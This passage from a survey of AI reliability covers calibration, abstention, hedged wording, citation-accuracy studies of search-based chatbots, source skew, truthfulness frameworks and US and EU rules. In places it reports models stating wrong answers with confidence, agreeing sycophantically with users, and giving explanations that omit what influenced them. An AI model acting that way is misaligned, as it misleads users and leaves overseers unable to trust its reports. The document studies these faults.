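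All four models were still overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. With the 3-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Later models may do better.

Few tests or developers appear to have adopted this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The Omniscience Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, also deducts points for wrong answers. But in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular tests still marked answers as simply right or wrong.

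### How overall calibration can hide a bias

A model can be calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for every group. Suppose it answers 900 questions about one group and 100 about another, always with 80% confidence.

| Questions about | Number | Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 900 | 738 | 82% | 80% |
| Second group | 100 | 62 | 62% | 80% |
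| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The overall calibration error is zero, but the model is slightly underconfident about the first group and overconfident by 18 points about the second. Someone who asks about the second group will trust the answers far too much. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because a single temperature moves confidence for both groups in the same direction.

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires confidence to match accuracy, within a tolerance α, for every group on a chosen list and at every confidence level:

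|average of (y − f) over answers about group S with confidence v| ≤ α

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the model's confidence. The groups can overlap, so the list might include women, nurses and women who are nurses.

The method starts with the model's confidence scores and looks for a group and confidence level where the gap is larger than α. It shifts those scores to close the gap, then searches again. Closing a gap of Δ for a share q of all answers lowers the average squared error of the scores by qΔ². Correcting the second group in the example lowers it by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process eventually stops if it ignores very small groups.

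The main difficulty is collecting enough data. With 100 questions about the second group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 62% plus or minus about 9.5 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,260 questions with known answers. If only one question in ten concerns the group, developers who collect questions at random need about 22,600, and they need many more if the model uses several confidence levels. Adding groups takes relatively few extra questions, because the same questions can be used for many groups, but small groups and strict tolerances require many more. Developers also need a way to tell which group a question concerns.

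Multicalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing its answers, so the model is still right on only 62% of the questions about the second group. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, it will answer all the questions about the first group and none about the second. Accurate confidence can therefore lead to unequal service, and only making the model more accurate on the second group would fix that.

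### What abstention costs

A model that withholds answers to avoid errors also withholds right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why by separating calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated but has no discrimination, so it could avoid its errors only by answering nothing.

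Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, the ranking score from the pneumonia project. Here it measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss of right answers was about 28%, and that loss fell below 5% only when the AUC reached 0.95.

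These figures come from a simulation with a strict target, and a less strict one would withhold fewer right answers. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the check removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and only about 14% of its right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a missing one, while someone trying to remember the title of a film may prefer a guess.

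Web search reduces the number of questions a model cannot answer, but when a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or abstain.

### Calibrated numbers and confident wording

Most users never see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its words. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that calibration is therefore not enough. In one of his examples, a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every reply as "The answer is X", users have no warning that 30% of the replies are wrong.

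DeVilling blames feedback training, because raters prefer fluent, assertive answers. His claim that the reward contains no incentive for truth is too strong, since Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured the truthful reply on most of the questions they tested. His paper is a conceptual argument without new measurements, but his central point does not depend on them, because a calibration score computed from hidden probabilities does not measure how a reply is worded.

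Adding more cautious phrases would not necessarily help. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 argumentative texts by people with 75 by four language models. The models' texts contained about twice as many signs of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, which is language that sounds uncertain without specifying what is uncertain. Their rhetoric was also more elaborate relative to the evidence they signalled.

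The comparison is uneven because the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors had no such instruction. This may explain some of the models' extra hesitancy. The study also counted features of the wording without checking whether the hedged claims were more often wrong. Still, the study is a reminder that a hedge is useful only if it appears more often on doubtful claims than on sound ones.

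### Hedging instead of withholding

Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer more questions and express their uncertainty in words, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. A model should state an answer firmly if it would give the same one nearly every time, and say that it is unsure if repeated attempts would produce conflicting answers. They see this as part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. An agent, for example, could search the web only when its confidence is low.

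If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 60 of them will be right. If it abstains, users lose those right answers. If it states all 100 firmly, users get about 40 errors presented as facts. If it hedges, users get all 100 answers with a warning to check them.

Yona and colleagues think this goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors, because a model's wording has to match only its internal state, not the outside world. Current models are far from reaching it, and training them to do so is difficult. An example that teaches a model to say "I don't know" becomes misleading if the model later learns the fact. A model may also learn a crude rule, such as hedging about every obscure name regardless of how uncertain it is.

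One objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit its doubts to a particular date or line of code instead of hedging throughout. Another objection is that models may contain better information about the truth than current methods can extract, so researchers should keep improving discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Yona and colleagues support that work but doubt that such information exists for every obscure fact.

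As part of their solution, Yona and colleagues redefine hallucinations as confident errors, so a hedged error no longer counts, although it is just as false. This change helps users only if they treat hedged answers with more care, and the researchers do not test whether users do this.

Faithful uncertainty also does little to prevent bias. A model that has thoroughly learned a stereotype or a popular falsehood will repeat it almost every time, so its internal confidence will be high and stating it firmly will count as faithful. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can correct them.

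## Sources, outside checks and rules for reliable answers

A model's confidence doesn't reveal a falsehood it has learned thoroughly, so the check has to come from outside the model. The most common outside check is a link to a web page, and researchers have measured how often these links support what the model wrote. Most plans for independent judges of truthfulness are still proposals, and government rules are too new to have shown results.

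### How a model answers from web pages

In retrieval, a program fetches documents related to a question and adds their text to the model's input. The model can then use facts that were rare in its training text or are newer than its training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The model decides whether to search and, if so, turns the user's message into one or more short queries. A search engine returns a few pages for each query, and the model may then search again with more specific words. Finally, it writes an answer from the pages and what it learned in training, and attaches links to some claims.

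Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 requests, then switched searching off and repeated the requests that had led to a search. A language model rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Requests that led to a search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
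| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Searching made three of the models more accurate and Claude slightly less accurate. The ratings are rough, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time. The table also can't be used to rank the models, because each model chose which requests to search for.

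### How often the cited page supports the claim

To test citations, researchers split an answer into separate claims, fetch the cited pages and judge whether the pages support each claim:

citation accuracy = claims that the cited pages support / claims checked

If an answer makes ten claims, gives links for eight, and the linked pages support six, its citation accuracy is 75%, but a reader can confirm only 60% of its claims.

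Results vary widely, even for the same product. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers summaries that Google showed for trending searches in March and April 2026. The cited pages supported 89% of 98,020 claims, contradicted or gave conflicting evidence on 4%, and did not mention the other 7%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,611 health questions entered in September 2026 and estimates that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements the researchers could check.

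The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Trending searches are mostly short and often about sport or entertainment, while the health questions averaged 44 words. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every page the summary cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only statements that Google had attached a citation to. The studies also used different programs as judges. The program in the health study was stricter than people and gave a raw figure of 47%, which the researchers corrected to 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%.

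Research agents, which read many pages and write a long report, have had similarly mixed results. Citation accuracy on *DRBench*, a set of research tasks from 2025, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). But in *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found an accuracy of only 39% to 77% for eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94% of these models' links worked, and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, so a reader who glances at a linked page will usually be reassured, whether or not it contains the claim.

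Letting agents search more made their citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

Their scores may be too low. The relevance check covered only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the factual check had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down. The researchers also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it, although the link may have applied to only one of them. These choices could lower every score, but they don't obviously explain why the scores fell so far as searching increased.

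Completely invented links have become uncommon. Amani and colleagues classed 1–2% of cited links as made up. But an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found problems with sources in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### A supported claim can still be wrong

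Citation accuracy measures whether a reader can check an answer, which is only one part of reliability. If a page contains the false claim that antibiotics cure colds, a model that repeats the claim and links to the page has cited it accurately. A model can also make a correct claim but link to a page that doesn't mention it.

Agnoli and colleagues measured the quality of Google's summaries separately from how well the cited pages supported them. They had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against doctors' lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. The summaries earned 54% of the points for accuracy and 22% of those for completeness. Where doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, 22% of the summaries made one. Summaries whose cited pages supported them well scored no better than the rest, and those with no citations scored about the same as those with some.

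One explanation is that Gemini, the model behind the summaries, answers mainly from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that seem to match. Another is that the pages are out of date. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which was right, because that would require comparing these answers with the ones Gemini gives when it cannot search.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that retrieval makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", because the model is still only predicting probable text. If knowing more means being right more often, the accuracy gains of three of the four models above are evidence against the claim that retrieval doesn't make a system more knowing. The claim that it makes a system more convincing has better support. Agnoli and colleagues cite research that people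 trust answers more when they come with citations, and that they rarely check the citations.

### How a skewed choice of sources brings bias back

Retrieval changes the data a model uses when it answers, so it can correct a gap in the training text. It can also introduce a new skew, because someone has to choose the pages. In the donated conversations, ten websites supplied 21% of all ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube ranked highest for both but did not appear in Claude's results, while the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's. People who ask different chatbots the same question may therefore get answers based on different parts of the web.

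A skew in the available pages can also grow. Suppose that 70% of the pages about some minority repeat a myth, and a model reads five of them at random and sides with the majority. The chance that at least three of the five repeat the myth is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 15 pages, the chance rises to 95%. The same kind of amplification occurs when a model always picks the most likely word, and reading more pages makes it worse. A model can avoid it only if the model or the search engine gives more weight to better sources.

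It is unclear whether Google's summaries use better or worse sources than its ordinary results. Xu and colleagues gave each website a credibility score from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But they had scores for only about half of the links in the ordinary results and 60% of those in the summaries. Agnoli and colleagues examined individual health pages and found the reverse. The summaries cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more and hospitals and health services less, and the cited pages scored slightly worse on four of six quality measures. Both studies found that the summaries often did not cite the pages Google ranked highest. For the health questions, the summaries cited only 44% of the top five results.

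A citation test will not detect an unreliable source. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that chatbots were using material from an outlet under European sanctions. A chatbot that faithfully summarised an article from that outlet would receive a perfect score for citation accuracy.

Retrieval also does not remove the effects of feedback training. Models take most of their search terms from the user's message and the earlier conversation, so a user who asks why a certain group is dangerous may get pages that say it is. A sycophantic model could then cite those pages to support its agreement with the user. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

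### The Google DeepMind framework

Citations address only one of the qualities people expect of a trustworthy source. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research have proposed a broader framework, which nobody has tested as a whole, for AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. They say these systems need competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour, as well as supporting institutions around them.

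If someone asks such a system whether a town's tap water is safe, a competent system would distinguish the laboratory's measurements from residents' guesses. It would also keep its knowledge consistent as facts change. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update its information about the Church's views. They want experts to set minimum standards for each field, such as medicine or law, before developers release a system for use in it.

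Falsifiability means that the system states its claim in a way that others could prove wrong. For the tap water, its answer would include the test results it used, how it chose between conflicting ones, and the lead level above which its conclusion would be wrong. Marchal and colleagues compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

This is the hardest of the three properties to achieve, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers, as the paired-input tests on gender and race showed. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that research on models' internal workings will solve it, but do not assume that such methods will work on the largest models. A list of test results is useful even when a model's explanations are inaccurate, because anyone can look up the results.

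Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. For example, a virtuous system would mention that nobody had tested the water since May, and would look for evidence against its own conclusion. The researchers judge that current models show these virtues only to a limited extent and lose them easily. They suggest rewarding models for describing their uncertainty accurately, which would change the training objective, and penalising systems that reach their goals by misleading a person or another system.

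Provenance systems record where information came from. A watermark such as Google's SynthID can show that a model produced a text or image. Marchal and colleagues want records that also show who ran the model, which version it was and who authorised it, with a cryptographic signature at each step. They concede that provenance shows who produced something rather than whether it is true. For example, a water company's signature on its test results would prove that the results came from the company and that nobody had altered them since, but not that the company had measured correctly.

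"Knowledge sanctuaries" are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and museums would maintain them as a reference for both people and machines. A sanctuary might, for example, hold decades of water measurements that no model had rewritten. Such collections could also preserve the rare cases that disappear when models train on each other's output. But people still choose what goes into a sanctuary, and curators who left out a minority's history would build that bias into the reference.

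Marchal and colleagues list further limits. Provenance records could help governments or companies track people, and if only some developers adopted them, honest material without a record would look suspect. Detailed explanations can make people trust a system more without checking it. Users may also dislike a system that challenges them, which gives companies a reason not to build one. Standards of evidence differ between cultures, and the harm that reliance on AI does to people's thinking could take years to measure.

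In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) worries that as models become more accurate, people will have less reason to understand why an answer is right, and a society could end up with many correct beliefs that few people can justify. Hila's proposed guidelines for individuals, standards for institutions and legal limits are also untested.

### Standards of truthfulness, and who would judge them

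The earlier paper *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that outsiders enforce a duty on AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as very likely to be false. The standard does not depend on whether the system believed the statement, as a test for lying would, because it is hard to establish what a model believes. A chatbot in 2026 would breach the standard by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, but not by repeating a well-supported medical finding that new research overturned a year later.

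Evans and colleagues proposed institutions to enforce the standard. One would test systems before release and certify those that were truthful enough. Another would hear complaints after release and decide whether a particular statement violated the standard. No country appears to have set up such institutions for AI. Evans and colleagues also suggested training models on carefully checked examples and judgments, which would address the raters and the data as well as the finished system.

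One objection is that someone must decide what is true, and a government that controlled the judges could penalize models for accurate statements it disliked. Evans and colleagues accept that political interests could take over these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

One reply is that societies already make such decisions. Courts rule on disputed facts in libel cases, and advertising regulators decide whether a product does what its maker claims. They rely on published evidence, rights of appeal and a rule about who has to prove what. An institution that judged only clear falsehoods and left open questions alone would need less power than the objection implies. Marchal and colleagues similarly want agreement on procedure, with transparent decisions that can be revised and that no single owner controls.

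The reply works for Sydney and Canberra but is weaker for politics, where the choice of cases matters as much as the verdicts. Suppose a model produces 50 falsehoods that favour the left and 50 that favour the right. An institution examines 40 that favour the left and 10 that favour the right, and judges every one correctly. After the developer fixes them, 10 falsehoods that favour the left and 40 that favour the right remain. To prevent this, the institution would have to choose its cases at random or publish how it chose them.

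Tests can provide some checks on reliability without legal power. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, has 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. This fits the theory that models that predict human text better also repeat popular falsehoods more faithfully. Outside groups now run tests too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to publish results from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, starting with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

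Testers can check some epistemic virtues without an official answer. A tester could show a model two studies with identical methods and opposite political conclusions, and see whether it finds more faults in one. The tester could also object to an answer, once with new evidence and once without. A model with good habits would change its answer more often when given new evidence, while a sycophantic one would change it either way. These tests measure consistency and cannot replace a check on the facts, because a model that was equally wrong in every case could still pass.

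### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Governments have begun to write requirements of this kind into law. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not distort its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

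The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on how to apply the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts and collect documents from sellers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. No published study appears to have compared models' accuracy or slant before and after the change.

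Supporters of the order can point to real faults in AI models. Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers were false, Americans of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' chatbots, and several models favoured women and black applicants in hiring tests. A buyer is also entitled to say what it wants, and the order does not ban any model from the public market. Companies can comply partly by disclosing their instructions and test results, so officials don't have to judge every answer.

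Critics reply that the order is itself not neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as dogma. An official who disliked an accurate answer about racial discrimination could call it ideological, and a company that wanted to keep its contracts might remove the answer in advance. The order also gives truthfulness and neutrality equal standing and does not explain which should prevail when they conflict, as they can when users perceive a true answer as slanted.

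The ban on deliberate partisan judgments addresses developers' instructions and their choices in later training. It does little about unintended slant, such as slant from the mix of pretraining documents or from raters who share an outlook. The truth-seeking principle covers false answers whatever their cause, but it depends on someone noticing them.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose. A company that has never recorded applicants' ethnicity can't easily measure whether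 its system treats ethnic groups differently.

Representative data would have helped with the face recognition programs that made more errors on some groups. It helps less where the recorded decisions were unjust, as in the example of loan officers who turned down women, so the duty to look for discrimination matters more there. The rules also do not fit language models well. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's chatbot cannot inspect or change the text the chatbot learned from.

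The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. This could help outsiders find a skew in the data, but the Act does not require a chatbot's answers to be true.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Business groups had complained about cost and uncertainty, while civil rights groups objected that a delay would leave people without protection. Even on the original timetable, the rules would have been in force for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to show whether they reduce bias.

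The American order would not have covered the hostile answers that Google's AI Overviews gave about Africans and Algerians in August 2026, because Google was not selling them to a federal agency. The European rules on high-risk data would not have covered them either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include summaries above public search results.
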